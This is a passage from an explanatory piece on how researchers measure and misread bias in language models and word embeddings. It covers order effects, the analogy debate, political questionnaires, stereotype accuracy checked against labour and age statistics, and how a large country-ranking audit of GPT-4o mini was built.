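Each of the two figures combines an effect of A itself with an effect of its place in the list. Starting from an even 50%, A gains 15 points in either order and gains or loses another 25 depending on its position: 50 + 15 + 25 = 90 and 50 + 15 − 25 = 40. Position matters more here than anything the model has learned about A, and someone who never swapped the options would report 90%. A report should give both figures as well as the average, because a second model that picked A in 65% of runs in both orders would have the same average but no order effect.

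The number of runs matters too. The margin of error on the 50-point gap is about 36 points either way with ten runs in each order, and about 11 with 100.

Letting a model reason for longer doesn't necessarily help. If NeuronFeed's *Research shows AI reasoning models develop stronger position bias* is right, one small model's answers moved towards the answer position it favoured in 16% of cases early in its reasoning and 32% later on. The far larger DeepSeek-R1 had almost no such bias overall.

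### The programmer and the homemaker

In a well-known case involving word embeddings, a simpler technology than chatbots, the method ruled out one of the answers before anybody asked the question. An embedding gives each word a list of numbers, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. If a program takes the numbers for "king", subtracts those for "man" and adds those for "woman", the result is close to the numbers for "queen", so the program can solve puzzles like "man is to king as woman is to what?"

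*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) tried such puzzles on a widely used embedding of words from Google News. The answer to the puzzle in the title was "homemaker", and another answer was that father is to doctor as mother is to nurse. Research papers and popular articles repeated examples like these as proof that language software absorbs prejudice.

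*Fair is Better than Sensational* (Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, 2019) pointed out that the usual code for solving word analogies never returns a word that is already in the question. It therefore could not answer "man is to doctor as woman is to doctor", whatever the embedding contained. The rule exists because such puzzles normally expect four different words. Without it, the standard method's score on a common set of puzzles fell from 74% to 21%, mostly because the program repeated a word from the question, answering, for example, that man is to king as woman is to king.

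Nissim and colleagues switched off the rule, which had prevented the standard method from giving the unbiased answers, and asked the famous questions again. The method now answered "computer programmer" and "doctor". These answers don't show that the embedding is unbiased, though, because a program that answers "king" for a woman will tend to answer "doctor" for a woman too, whether or not the embedding links medicine with men.

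Bolukbasi and colleagues also used their own formula, which finds pairs of words that differ in the same way as "he" and "she". It still pairs "doctor" with "nurse" when the rule is off, but it gives a repeated word a score of zero, so it has much the same limitation. Its answer to "man is to doctor as woman is to what?" also depends on the settings. Nissim and colleagues got "doctors", "nurse", "midwife" and "gynecologist" by changing how many words the program could choose from and how similar the paired words had to be.

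People's expectations affected the results as well. In 2019 Manzini and colleagues reported the analogy "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police". They had accidentally entered the question backwards, and the program had actually produced "caucasian is to criminal as black is to police". They corrected this in later versions of the paper and reported new examples. When Nissim and colleagues tried to reproduce those, one of the reported words was around 7,000th in the program's list of answers, so far down that someone expecting a stereotype would usually find one by then.

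The evidence that survived does not rely on analogies. Bolukbasi and colleagues had also measured how far occupation names lean towards "she" or "he" in the embedding. "Homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" were at the "she" end, and "maestro" and "skipper" were at the "he" end. This ordering correlated moderately with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each job was (0.51), and strongly with the ordering in a second embedding built from a different corpus by a different method (0.81). Simply counting phrases would have missed some of this, because people write "male nurse" several times more often than "female nurse".

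Nissim and colleagues say that embeddings contain human biases, but they criticize using analogies to detect them. A reader who took this correction as proof that there was no bias would reject the sound measurement along with the faulty one.

### Letting a model decline to choose

The Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire, has 62 statements such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". People choose one of four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The test then places them from left to right on economics and from libertarian to authoritarian on social questions. By February 2024, twelve papers had used it to measure the politics of language models, and ten of them had forced the models to pick an answer.

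Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, tested the effect of forcing models to choose. They gave ten models the statements and the four options without telling them to pick one. The most compliant model chose an option for 76% of the statements, and four models, including three versions of GPT, never chose one. The researchers read 100 of the replies that did not pick an option. In 95, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion, and in 63 it argued both sides.

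Next they pressed harder, adding lines such as "or I will lose my job". The GPT-3.5 models mostly complied and the GPT-4 models mostly did not. The pressure therefore produced scores only for some models, which would have stayed neutral without it.

Small changes in wording shifted the scores substantially. Asking GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion, instead of asking how it "perceives" each statement, moved its position from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4), where negative numbers mean left and libertarian. That shift is larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's own 2020 chart. GPT-3.5 also contradicted itself across ten paraphrases on 23 of the 62 statements. For example, it agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view".

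In the last experiment the models wrote freely, for example in a blog post, but still had to take a clear stance. On 19 statements, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format and mostly disagreed in free text. A model from the company Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model switched in the other direction on any statement. A hidden ideology can't easily explain this one-way shift. It is easier to explain if the multiple-choice format makes models more likely to agree with whatever statement they are given.

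Both models did, however, stay in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under all ten paraphrases. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025), which uses the same test, cites research in which the direction of models' lean was consistent across several questionnaires, but limits its conclusions to positions on this one. The direction of the lean was therefore more consistent than its distance from the center, at least for the models of early 2024, which developers have since replaced.

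### Changing the language

A more recent experiment, *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026), does not use a questionnaire. It had 11 models write about 14 topics, such as immigration and public transport, in response to requests in 16 languages. For each topic in each language, each model wrote ten passages in favour, ten against and ten neutral ones. The researchers then used software to place the neutral passages on a line between the same model's passages for and against.

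On every topic, the neutral passages leaned differently depending on the language of the request, and varied much less with the choice of model. No language shifted them in the same direction on every topic, so a reader cannot apply a fixed correction for Thai, for example. The pattern was similar across models from nine developers, so someone who asked several chatbots the same question in English would have seen little of it.

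By far the largest influence was the wording. Of all the variation between passages, 88% arose among requests in the same language, on the same topic, to the same model. These differed in details such as whether they asked for a news article or a report. The remaining 12% splits as follows:

| Source of variation | Share of all variation |
|---|---|
| Wording of the request and other differences within a combination | 88% |
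| Language, alone or together with topic or model | about 7.4% |
| Topic | about 3.1% |
| Model | about 1.4% |

Amayuelas and colleagues repeated the neutral requests with randomness in word choice turned off, and the split stayed the same. Repeating a question word for word can therefore be misleading, because the answer looks steady even though a small rewording would shift it.

Some of the language effect may come from translation, because the researchers had only one translation of each phrase. To estimate how much, they swapped near-synonyms such as "about" and "regarding" within a language. This moved the neutral passages by 0.16 on their scale, compared with 0.28 for a change of language and 0.09 for a change of model. To explain the whole effect, a different translation would need to move the passages considerably more than a synonym does.

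The figures do not show that all models have similar politics either. Each model's own arguments for and against set the two ends of its scale, so a model could appear centred even if both sets of arguments leaned left.

These results are relevant to reports that rank chatbots by their politics. *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026) summarises a Washington Post test in which ChatGPT most often gave left-leaning arguments, while Gemini gave both left- and right-leaning ones. Before treating these leanings as traits of the products, a reader would want to know how much the results change when the Post's questions are reworded.

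### Existing plans and new ones

In *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice*, Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo made a subtler change to their prompts by varying which option was already in place. In one pair of prompts, described in ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), a political staffer asks whether to make wind turbines pause while birds migrate, which would reduce the emissions they save by 1%. The chatbot advises against it. If the pause is already policy and the staffer asks about repealing it, the same chatbot advises keeping it.

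The researchers wrote 24 such scenarios and ran each with every whole-percentage trade-off from 1 to 100, once as a new plan and once as an existing one. The six chatbots gave 28,800 responses in total. They recommended going ahead about 70% of the time with existing plans and 34% with new ones. The average is 52%, which would look balanced.

Asking a different chatbot would not have helped much, because the choice of chatbot accounted for only 6.2% of the variation. Rewording the question would help more. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes models that favour inaction in moral dilemmas and also lean towards answering "no", even where "yes" to an equivalent question would be the better answer. A habit of answering "no" would also explain the reversal over the turbines, since the chatbot answers "no" to the pause and then "no" to repealing it. Asking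 whether to keep the pause would distinguish this habit from a preference for the status quo, which would lead to a "yes".

Some difference between the two framings may also be reasonable, since an existing policy has usually been debated already and repealing it takes effort. Other changes in the question *should* change the answer. According to the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026), chatbots recommended electric cars more often to users who said they lived in Norway than to users in Canada, which makes sense given how many Norwegians buy them. But in both countries the chatbots recommended electric cars less often than people were already buying them, which is the sign of bias. Advice on recipes and home heating showed no strong sign of this bias.

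Chatbots recommended going ahead 70% of the time for existing plans and 34% of the time otherwise, so they were about twice as likely to do so for existing plans. The subheading of DeWeerdt's *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action* (2026) said "7.5 times more likely", which is impossible because 7.5 times 34% is 255%. The researchers had found that the odds were 7.5 times higher. Odds compare how often something happens with how often it does not, so 70% is odds of 70 to 30, and 34% is odds of 34 to 66. The ratio between those is about 4.5, and the study's figure is probably higher because the researchers compared matching scenarios before averaging.

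### When the answer is polite

Tuning can hide an association without removing it, so a stereotype-free answer to a direct question is also weak evidence that the association is gone. In an earlier experiment, GPT-3.5 produced sentence completions such as "Women are nurses as Men are surgeons" and then, when asked to judge them, labelled them as wrong.

*Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (Lee and Lai, 2025) cites that experiment but studies how models reach an answer instead of the answer itself. It adapts the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to measure how quickly people sort words into categories. For example, people are usually slower when they have to press the same key for women and careers than when they press the same key for men and careers.

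Lee and Lai applied the idea to reasoning models, which write out working before they answer. They told a model to always sort men under "career" and women under "family", or the reverse, and then gave it a name such as Steve. Both instructions are easy to follow, so the answer reveals little, and Lee and Lai instead counted the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the working.

OpenAI's o3-mini used 53% more tokens on average when the instruction went against the usual association. The difference was clear in nine of ten tests, ranging from 0.53 to 1.26 standard deviations. DeepSeek-R1 showed a smaller difference in eight of the ten. Not all the tests were about people. One paired flowers and insects with pleasant and unpleasant words, so extra tokens can reflect a harmless association.

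Dang, Li and colleagues (2026) find in *The First Impression Problem* that reasoning models form a guess straight away and tend to produce longer reasoning when their later steps conflict with it. This may explain Lee and Lai's result, since the guess in their test could be the learned association, which the model then has to override.

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet often used more tokens, not fewer, on the stereotyped pairings of race and gender. Its reasoning mentioned the Implicit Association Test by name in 16% of cases, and averaged 380 tokens in those cases, against 243 in the rest. The model was often reasoning about whether it should do the task at all. A token count therefore reflects both the strength of an association and caution about the question, so Claude's reversed result doesn't show that it had no association to override.

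Refusals can also depend on the instruction. About 84% of Claude's refusals came when the instruction followed the stereotype, but about 85% of o3-mini's came when the instruction went against it. Counting refusals alone would make both models look cautious, although o3-mini was mostly refusing instructions that contradicted stereotypes.

Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, found associations like these in all ten models they tested, most strongly for race and socioeconomic status. Stronger associations predicted more discriminatory choices in medical decision tasks. Step-by-step reasoning did not significantly reduce the associations in their tests, but *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports reductions of up to 91% from reasoning in some settings, with large differences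 between models and topics.

The two results may reflect different models and tests, so neither shows how a particular chatbot will behave. Someone who wants to know whether a chatbot that speaks politely about different groups also treats them equally in medical decisions has to test it on those decisions, changing only the patient's group. If the decisions stay the same in every wording and order, an association that appears only in token counts is a poor reason to distrust them.

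## Checking the association against measurements

A stable answer can still be false, so the next check compares it with a measurement that does not depend on the model. It takes four steps:

1. Name the property precisely enough to measure it. "Nurses are women" becomes "the share of nurses who are women".
2. Find a measurement that somebody made without using the model or the text it learned from, for the same people, place and period.
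3. Compare the two across many cases, since a single agreement can be luck.
4. Read the result as a match, an exaggeration, an inversion or no relation.

The invented figures below show what these results look like. Each number is the percentage of women in a job.

| | Job A | Job B | Job C | Correlation with the measured figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 20 | 50 | 80 | |
| Match | 20 | 50 | 80 | 1 |
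| Exaggeration | 5 | 50 | 95 | 1 |
| Right order, wrong level | 35 | 65 | 95 | 1 |
| Inversion | 80 | 50 | 20 | −1 |
| No relation | 60 | 30 | 60 | 0 |

A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. Here it is 1 for three sets of answers, only one of which is right, so a high correlation doesn't show how far off the figures are. A reader also needs the average difference, which is 15 points where the level is wrong, and the spread between jobs A and C, which is 90 points in the exaggerated answers and 60 in reality.

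In these terms, a model that learned from the ferry newspapers exaggerates how often the Norvale ferry is late and inverts the ranking of the two ferries.

A model's association is easy to check against the wrong measurement. Another chatbot is not an independent measure. A survey of what people think about nurses is independent of the model, but it measures beliefs about nurses rather than facts about them. If the published table used for the check was in the model's training data, the model may have memorised it. Its correct answer would then repeat the statisticians' finding, and the agreement would not be evidence that the model's other associations are sound.

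### Properties without an agreed measure

For laziness, the check fails at the first step, choosing a measure. Hours worked, television hours and unemployment would rank the states differently. A state with many pensioners would look lazy by hours worked per resident and perhaps industrious by hours worked per employee. Anyone who picks the measure after seeing the answer can probably find one that agrees with it, so neither "Mississippi" nor the claim that Mississippians are not lazy can count as a finding.

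Beauty has the same problem. Researchers can average people's ratings of faces or cities, but the average measures the taste of the people they asked. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) points out that stereotypes often include judgments that have no well-defined ground truth, such as that one group is superior to another. Researchers do try to measure some traits, such as intelligence, but they disagree about how to do it.

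A reader can still replace the claim with a narrower one, such as "employed people in Mississippi work fewer hours a week than employed people in Vermont", and check that against labour statistics. Any result would be a finding about working hours.

### Word associations and the workforce

Jobs are the usual test case because governments count who does them. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, studied word embeddings, the technology behind the programmer and homemaker puzzle. They first reproduced known results from the Implicit Association Test, such as people's tendency to link flowers with pleasant things and insects with unpleasant ones. In Popular Science's *Language is training artificial intelligence to replicate human bias*, Caliskan said she then compared the embedding with the percentage of women in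 50 occupations, using 2015 figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The embedding's associations between jobs and gender tracked those percentages.

The researchers concluded that text contains "recoverable and accurate imprints" of historic biases. "Accurate" here describes the imprint, since an embedding can accurately record a false prejudice. The comparison with labour statistics shows that this particular association was also true of the workforce.

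Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, ran a similar comparison and extended it back to 1910. They measured each occupation's lean toward women, meaning how much closer its word lay to words for women than to words for men. In an embedding built from Google News, the share of women in the occupation in 2015, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 46% of the variation in this lean. Jobs split about evenly between women and men had no measurable lean, so the point of no lean was roughly correct, as was the order of the occupations.

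The relationship between an occupation's gender lean and its share of women workers barely changed over time. In separate embeddings for each decade from 1910 to 1990, built from historical American English, a lean of −0.05 corresponded to a workforce of about 12% women, whichever decade the text came from. From the 1950s to the 1990s, the average lean moved towards zero as more women entered these occupations. Such associations therefore reflect more than prejudice, because they are also a fairly good record of who did which job.

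Garg and colleagues then tested whether the embedding was closer to the workforce or to people's beliefs about it. For occupations with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotypically male or female they were, the ratings accounted for 66% of the variation in the lean and the actual shares for 41%. When both were in the same calculation, only the ratings helped to predict the lean. The simplest explanation is that people's beliefs partly follow the workforce, and text follows the beliefs. The raters came from an online platform and may not represent Americans in general.

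An association can arise from something irrelevant. The researchers used common surnames to represent ethnic groups, and the occupation closest to white surnames was "smith". Because Smith is a common surname among white Americans, they left the word out of their calculations. That example would not have misled anyone, but the same kind of accident is harder to spot when the result is plausible.

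### The right order at the wrong level

Chatbots differ from earlier models because developers tune them. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, asked ten models, including versions of GPT-4o and Gemini, to open a story about a character in one of 106 occupations. Each model wrote 75 stories per occupation, and the researchers inferred the character's gender from the name.

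In the stories, women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, and men did so in five. The share of male characters was on average 14 to 29 percentage points lower than the share of men in labour statistics, depending on the model. In jobs with a balanced or slightly male workforce, such as lawyer, the characters were often mostly women.

The result was different when Chen and colleagues compared the order of the occupations using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The rankings from all ten models agreed better with human ratings of stereotypes than with labour statistics. The gap was small for GPT-4o (0.57 against 0.54) and larger for Google's small Gemma 2 model (0.74 against 0.66). The human ratings came from 2003 and the labour statistics from 2023, so the models' rankings were slightly closer to the stereotypes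 people held two decades earlier than to who was doing the jobs.

Chen and colleagues suspect tuning, partly because GPT-2 XL, a model from before heavy tuning became common, wrote about men in 82% of its stories. But GPT-2 XL also differs from GPT-4o in almost every other way. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) could isolate the effect of tuning in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* because OLMo 3, a fully open model, comes with a saved copy from each stage of training. They had four copies write 9,600 short narratives about workers in 15 occupations, without specifying the workers' gender.

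Each stage of tuning raised the odds that the worker was a woman. After the last stage, the odds were 3.14 times those of the untuned model, which would turn an even split into about 76% women. But the stereotyped order of occupations remained. The odds of a woman were about eight times higher for a secretary than for an artist, and more than 150 times lower for a carpenter than for an artist.

Tuning is only part of the explanation, because the untuned copy already gave a higher share of women than the labour statistics for nearly all of the 84 occupations the researchers considered. They also could not trace the shift to the tuning data. Words for women were only 7.7% more common there than words for men, and most mentions of the 15 occupations referred to men.

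A story about a female carpenter is not a claim that most carpenters are women. Gadhia and colleagues use the labour statistics as a reference point, not a target. The mismatch between the stories and the statistics becomes an error when somebody counts the characters to learn who does which job.

An audit can also check too few cases. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) lists the 11 of 67 occupations for which the image generator Midjourney drew a woman when given only the name of the job. Seven of these have a female majority in US labour data, newscasters are mostly men, and models, florists and cheerleaders have no published figure. The match looks reasonable for these 11, but to judge whether Midjourney draws too few women, a reader would also need to know how many of the other 56 occupations employ mostly women.

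### How old women are and how old they look online

Age is a good property for this check because people agree on how to measure it. In the United States, working women and men do not differ systematically in age. Occupations with more women do not have younger workers either. The correlation across 594 occupations was −0.05 in 2023. Guilbeault and colleagues compared these figures with nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, IMDb (a film database), Flickr and YouTube.

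Researchers took 3,495 social categories, such as doctor and neighbour, and had 6,392 crowd workers judge the age and gender of the faces that Google Images returned for them. The women looked younger than the men. Make-up or the raters' expectations could have made them seem so, so the researchers also used photographs of celebrities with known birth dates. In these, the women were on average 6.5 years younger than the men on IMDb, 5.4 years younger in Google Images and 3.3 years younger on Wikipedia. These ages are accurate, but celebrities are a poor sample of working women.

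Comparing the images with the workforce was harder because no official figures break down age by both gender and occupation. The researchers instead sorted 867 occupations into five broad industries and compared the average ages in each. Across these industries, the link between gender and age in the images had a correlation of 0.13 with the link in the official data, so one explains less than 2% of the variation in the other.

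The images also sometimes got the direction of the age gap wrong. They showed men as older than women in sales, production and services, where women were older in every year from 2019 to 2023, and in natural resources and construction, where women were older in two of those years. In management, the gap in the images was wider than in the official data for any year.

"Online images show the opposite of reality," Guilbeault says in an article by Walsh for the University of California. That is right for sales and services, but the overall correlation is weakly positive, so a fairer summary would be that the images are mostly unrelated to reality and reverse it in some industries. Because the comparison covers only five industries, it provides little evidence about any single occupation.

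Guilbeault and colleagues found the same pattern in nine language models, most of them older than today's chatbots. The more strongly GPT-2 Large associated a category with men, the more strongly it associated it with old age, with a correlation of 0.87. "Secretary" and "intern" were at the young, female end, and "chairman of the board" was at the old, male end. This correlation is between two associations inside the model, so it doesn't measure their accuracy. The researchers also compared the associations with official data and found that they helped to predict the real ages of women and men in different occupations, so the models' training text held some true information about age along with the distortion.

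In the next experiment, in June 2024, the researchers had ChatGPT, running on the small model GPT-4o mini, write nearly 40,000 résumés for 54 occupations. Most requests gave the applicant one of 32 names, half female and half male, matched for popularity, ethnicity and the age that people associate with them. On average, applicants with female names were 1.6 years younger than those with male names, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less experience. The age gap is modest, but the official figures provide no basis for one.

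ChatGPT then scored the same résumés from 1 to 100. Older applicants got higher scores, and age helped men more than women, but young women scored higher than young men. Science News' *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger* first reports that the chatbot rated the women's résumés lower, which is true of the older applicants, and mentions the reversal among the young further down.

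Finally, Guilbeault and colleagues tested whether the images affect what people believe. Of 500 Americans recruited to resemble the national population, 459 completed the task. One group searched Google for pictures of occupations, uploaded one for each and estimated the average age of people in that job. A control group searched for unrelated things, such as apples and guitars, and estimated ages for the same jobs.

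People who uploaded a picture of a woman guessed ages 1.75 years younger than the control group did, and those who uploaded a picture of a man guessed 0.64 years older. But participants chose the pictures themselves, so some of this gap may reflect what they already believed. The effect of those beliefs shows in the control group, where people who thought a job was mostly done by women also guessed younger ages, by 2.15 years. Searching for pictures widened that gap by another 0.84 years, a smaller effect than that of people's existing beliefs.

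### What Republicans see in an inkblot

For age, official figures already existed. Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026), in *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, chose a subject for which there were no figures and collected their own. They asked 300 people what they saw in four inkblots and eight abstract artworks, which have no conventional meaning. Each person looked at four pictures and gave three objects, three ideas and one feeling for each.

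For each of five pairs of groups, another 300 people then predicted what members of both groups would see. The pairs were Republicans and Democrats, men and women, extroverts and introverts, city and country people, and morning and night people. The researchers falsely told these participants that earlier research had found differences between the groups.

GPT-4o mini and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision did both tasks. For the first, the prompt gave each model an identity, such as "You are a Republican". For the second, each model got the same request as the people.

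To measure how different the groups' answers were, Zhao and colleagues gave each set of words to a model and asked which of the two groups it came from. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table shows how often GPT-4o mini answered correctly.

| Groups | What people saw | What people predicted | What GPT-4o mini predicted | What Llama predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans, Democrats | 49% | 65% | 90% | 79% |
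| Men, women | 54% | 75% | 85% | 90% |
| Extroverts, introverts | 60% | 77% | 100% | 97% |
| City, country | 51% | 75% | 95% | 95% |
| Morning, night | 52% | 78% | 97% | 86% |

The groups saw much the same things. People exaggerated the differences between groups in their predictions, and the models exaggerated them far more. The content of the models' predictions was also unlike anything the groups had seen, so Zhao and colleagues call this "stereotype hallucination". Under the four-step check, this result counts as "no relation".

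The method is weak because the model sorted the answers using only its own associations, with no prior data on how the real groups answered. It would therefore miss a real difference that went against the stereotype, and would easily sort predictions written by a similar model. Repeating the sorting with Llama gave the same broad pattern, with human answers at 46% to 55% and the models' predictions at 71% to nearly 100%. A separate comparison of the answers' similarity, which did not rely on sorting, also found little difference between the real groups.

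The false claim about earlier research may have led both people and models to invent differences, but it cannot explain why the models went so much further than the people.

The study's abstract says that models kept hallucinating stereotypes after "fine-tuning", which normally means further training. Zhao and colleagues instead put a person's answers to three pictures into the prompt and asked GPT-4o mini to predict that person's answers to the fourth. The predictions were still much more alike than real people's answers, but, like those answers, they barely differed between groups. The experiment therefore shows that the model understated the differences between individuals, not that it kept stereotyping them. It also did not repeat the task that had produced the stereotypes.

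Both models are small and date from 2024, and Zhao and colleagues recommend testing larger ones. But other models have also exaggerated real differences. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), political views explained 60% to 69% of the variation in gender-role attitudes among simulated survey respondents, compared with about 10% among real people.

### When a true association gives bad advice

Even an association that matches the measurements exactly may not reveal the cause. In a well-known example from the mid-1990s, a large American research project trained several kinds of model on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, recounts that one of these models learned that patients with asthma were *less* likely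 to die of pneumonia.

Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than pneumonia patients in general, because hospitals knew that asthma made pneumonia dangerous and usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked very well. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma also tend to seek help sooner.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of asthma patients with pneumonia would die if sent home and 5% would die in intensive care, while 11% of other pneumonia patients die. If hospitals send every asthma patient to intensive care, the records will show a death rate of 5% for asthma patients and 11% for the others. A model that learns this difference is correct about the records. But if a hospital used the model to decide who can safely go home, and so sent asthma patients home, their death rate would rise from 5% to 20%.

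Checking the model against the same records could not have caught the error, because the model matches those records. Doctors caught it because the system wrote its rules in a form people could read, and they knew the asthma rule made no medical sense. The project's neural networks were the most accurate option, but they were hard to inspect, as today's language models are. On one set of records they scored 0.86, compared with 0.77 for the standard statistical method, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The team still decided not to use them on patients, because it thought they had probably learned the asthma rule too and might have learned others that nobody had noticed.

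Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate type of readable model on 9,847 of the patients, tested it on another 4,352 and found the asthma pattern again. They could fix the model by deleting the asthma term or changing that term by hand to show a higher risk. The model also showed a lower risk for people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the researchers suspect has the same cause. A proper test would have meant withholding intensive care from some asthma patients to see how many died, which would be unethical.

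Whether such a model is good depends on what it is used for. In slides from a talk, Caruana (2022) calls the original model correct for an insurer, who wants to know how many patients will die under the care they normally get. Doctors deciding what care to give need a repaired version.

The same distinction applies to a chatbot's answer about jobs. "Most secretaries are women" is a well-founded answer to who does the work now. It does not explain why, and a recruiter who used it to choose between a man and a woman would be making the hospital's mistake. Past hiring decisions may have produced the pattern, just as the treatment of asthma patients produced the pattern in the hospital's data.

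### The dispute over whether stereotypes are accurate

Guilbeault and colleagues describe a disagreement among psychologists and philosophers about how often stereotypes are true. Some, including the psychologist Lee Jussim, hold that common stereotypes reflect observable facts about groups, since they would not otherwise have spread so widely. Others, including the philosopher Katherine Puddifoot and the psychologist Susan Fiske, hold that stereotypes are often exaggerated or illusory.

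The results on jobs favour the first camp. Some common beliefs about jobs, such as that most carpenters are men, are accurate. Gender associations in text from nine decades closely tracked women's share of occupations, and even the crowd workers' stereotypes were related to the real figures. In the image-search experiment, participants' guesses about the average age in an occupation also correlated with the official median.

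Some evidence also suggests that the stereotypes have weakened or matter less than people think. Guilbeault and colleagues cite research showing that gender stereotypes in text have declined over the past century, studies in which employers preferred women, and surveys that found no special bias against older women in some organisations.

The results on age and on inkblots favour the second view. The idea that women are younger than men appears across five online platforms and nine language models, but there is no such difference in the workforce. This undermines the argument from popularity, because the belief is widespread but wrong. In the inkblot study, people predicted group differences that hardly existed, although the researchers had encouraged them to do so.

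Part of the disagreement comes from which people the stereotype is meant to describe. Female celebrities on IMDb are younger than male ones, so someone who mostly sees celebrities can draw a correct conclusion about them and a false one about office workers. Both camps can also be right about different parts of the same belief, because a person can rank occupations correctly by their share of women and still overestimate the differences.

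Stereotypes may also become accurate because people act on them. Guilbeault and colleagues warn that if employers come to expect young women and older men, they may hire accordingly, and the official figures would then start to match the images. That match would not show that the stereotype was accurate when people began to believe it.

On the evidence here, stereotypes are most accurate about visible facts that many people encounter, such as who does which job, and least accurate where people see an unrepresentative sample or nothing at all. Even accurate stereotypes describe groups. In an occupation where 12% of workers are women, "probably a man" is a good guess about an unknown worker, but it doesn't help anyone judge whether a particular applicant can do the job.

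## Reading and reporting a bias audit

A bias audit systematically tests whether a model's outputs differ between groups or places, so its findings are about the model. The ranking of Mississippi as the laziest state came from such an audit. Some coverage treated the audit's rankings as information about the places, and some as evidence of what ChatGPT privately believes.

### What the researchers asked

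For *The silicon gaze* (2026), Kerche, Zook and Graham put 20.3 million questions to GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model, between March and May 2025. A typical question was "Which country is safer, Germany or Brazil?" Ordinary questions got long, diplomatic answers, so the researchers made every question a forced choice. In a separate instruction, they told the model to reply with the name alone and added, "You have to pick one."

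The researchers wrote 311 comparisons. Some have a fairly clear answer in published data, such as which country has the fastest-growing tech sector. Others, such as which country has smellier people, do not. The researchers asked about every pair of places twice, once in each order, because in early tests the model always chose the first-named country for some comparisons. A list of *n* places therefore needs *n* × (*n* − 1) questions for each comparison, which for 197 countries is 197 × 196 = 38,612.

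| Places | Number | Questions per comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 197 | 38,612 |
| US cities | 91 | 8,190 |
| UK cities | 79 | 6,162 |
| US states | 50 | 2,450 |
| Brazilian states | 27 | 702 |
| Neighbourhoods of New York, London and Rio de Janeiro | 73, 51 and 38 | 9,212 |

These add up to 65,328 questions per comparison, and 311 times that is 20,317,008, the published total. News stories about the laziest state cite the 20 million questions, but the ranking of states depends on only 2,450 of them.

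When the researchers repeated a question, they got the same answer 97% of the time, partly because they had set the randomness of the model's word choice close to zero. If the other 3% of answers change at random, a second run would change at least one of the two answers for about 6% of pairs (1 − 0.97² = 0.059), so the rankings should be quite repeatable. The 97% doesn't measure the effect of rewording a question, which can change answers much more.

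The small model cost a twentieth as much as GPT-4o, the most advanced OpenAI model available at the time, and the two chose differently only 3% of the time. But the researchers compared them on only one question, which country is more LGBTQ+ friendly. Countries have laws on that subject and people write about them a lot, so agreement on it is weak evidence that the two models would agree about laziness.

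### From answers to ranks

Suppose the audit covers three towns and asks which has better bread, putting each pair to the model in both orders. A town gains a point for each rival it beats in both orders and loses a point for each rival that beats it in both. If the answer changes with the order, or the model refuses to choose, neither town's score changes.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| A or B? | A |
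| B or A? | A |
| A or C? | A |
| C or A? | C |
| B or C? | B |
| C or B? | C |

The model picks town A over B in both orders, so A gets +1 and B gets −1. Whenever C is in the question, the model names whichever town comes first, so C ties with both and scores 0. The ranking is A, C, B. C ranks above B although they tied, so a newspaper that reported "C has better bread than B" would be reporting a preference the model never showed.

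A town can rank below one that it beat. If A beats three other towns but loses to D, and D ties with those three, A scores +2 and D scores +1.

Kerche and colleagues also tested whether each model's choices were transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. No model's choices were, so the audit had to cover all 19,306 pairs of countries. With transitive choices, a sorting procedure could have ranked the countries from about 1,300 pairs. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all three score 0, as they would if the model had no preference between them. Such cycles are hard to reconcile with the idea that the model contains a finished ranking that the questions merely reveal.

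About 16% of the comparisons between countries ended in a tie or a refusal. Ties and refusals were most common on insulting topics such as stupidity, ugliness, laziness and stinginess, and least common on safety, corruption and political stability. Kerche and colleagues strongly suspect that tuning explains this pattern, but they could not confirm it without access to OpenAI's training process.

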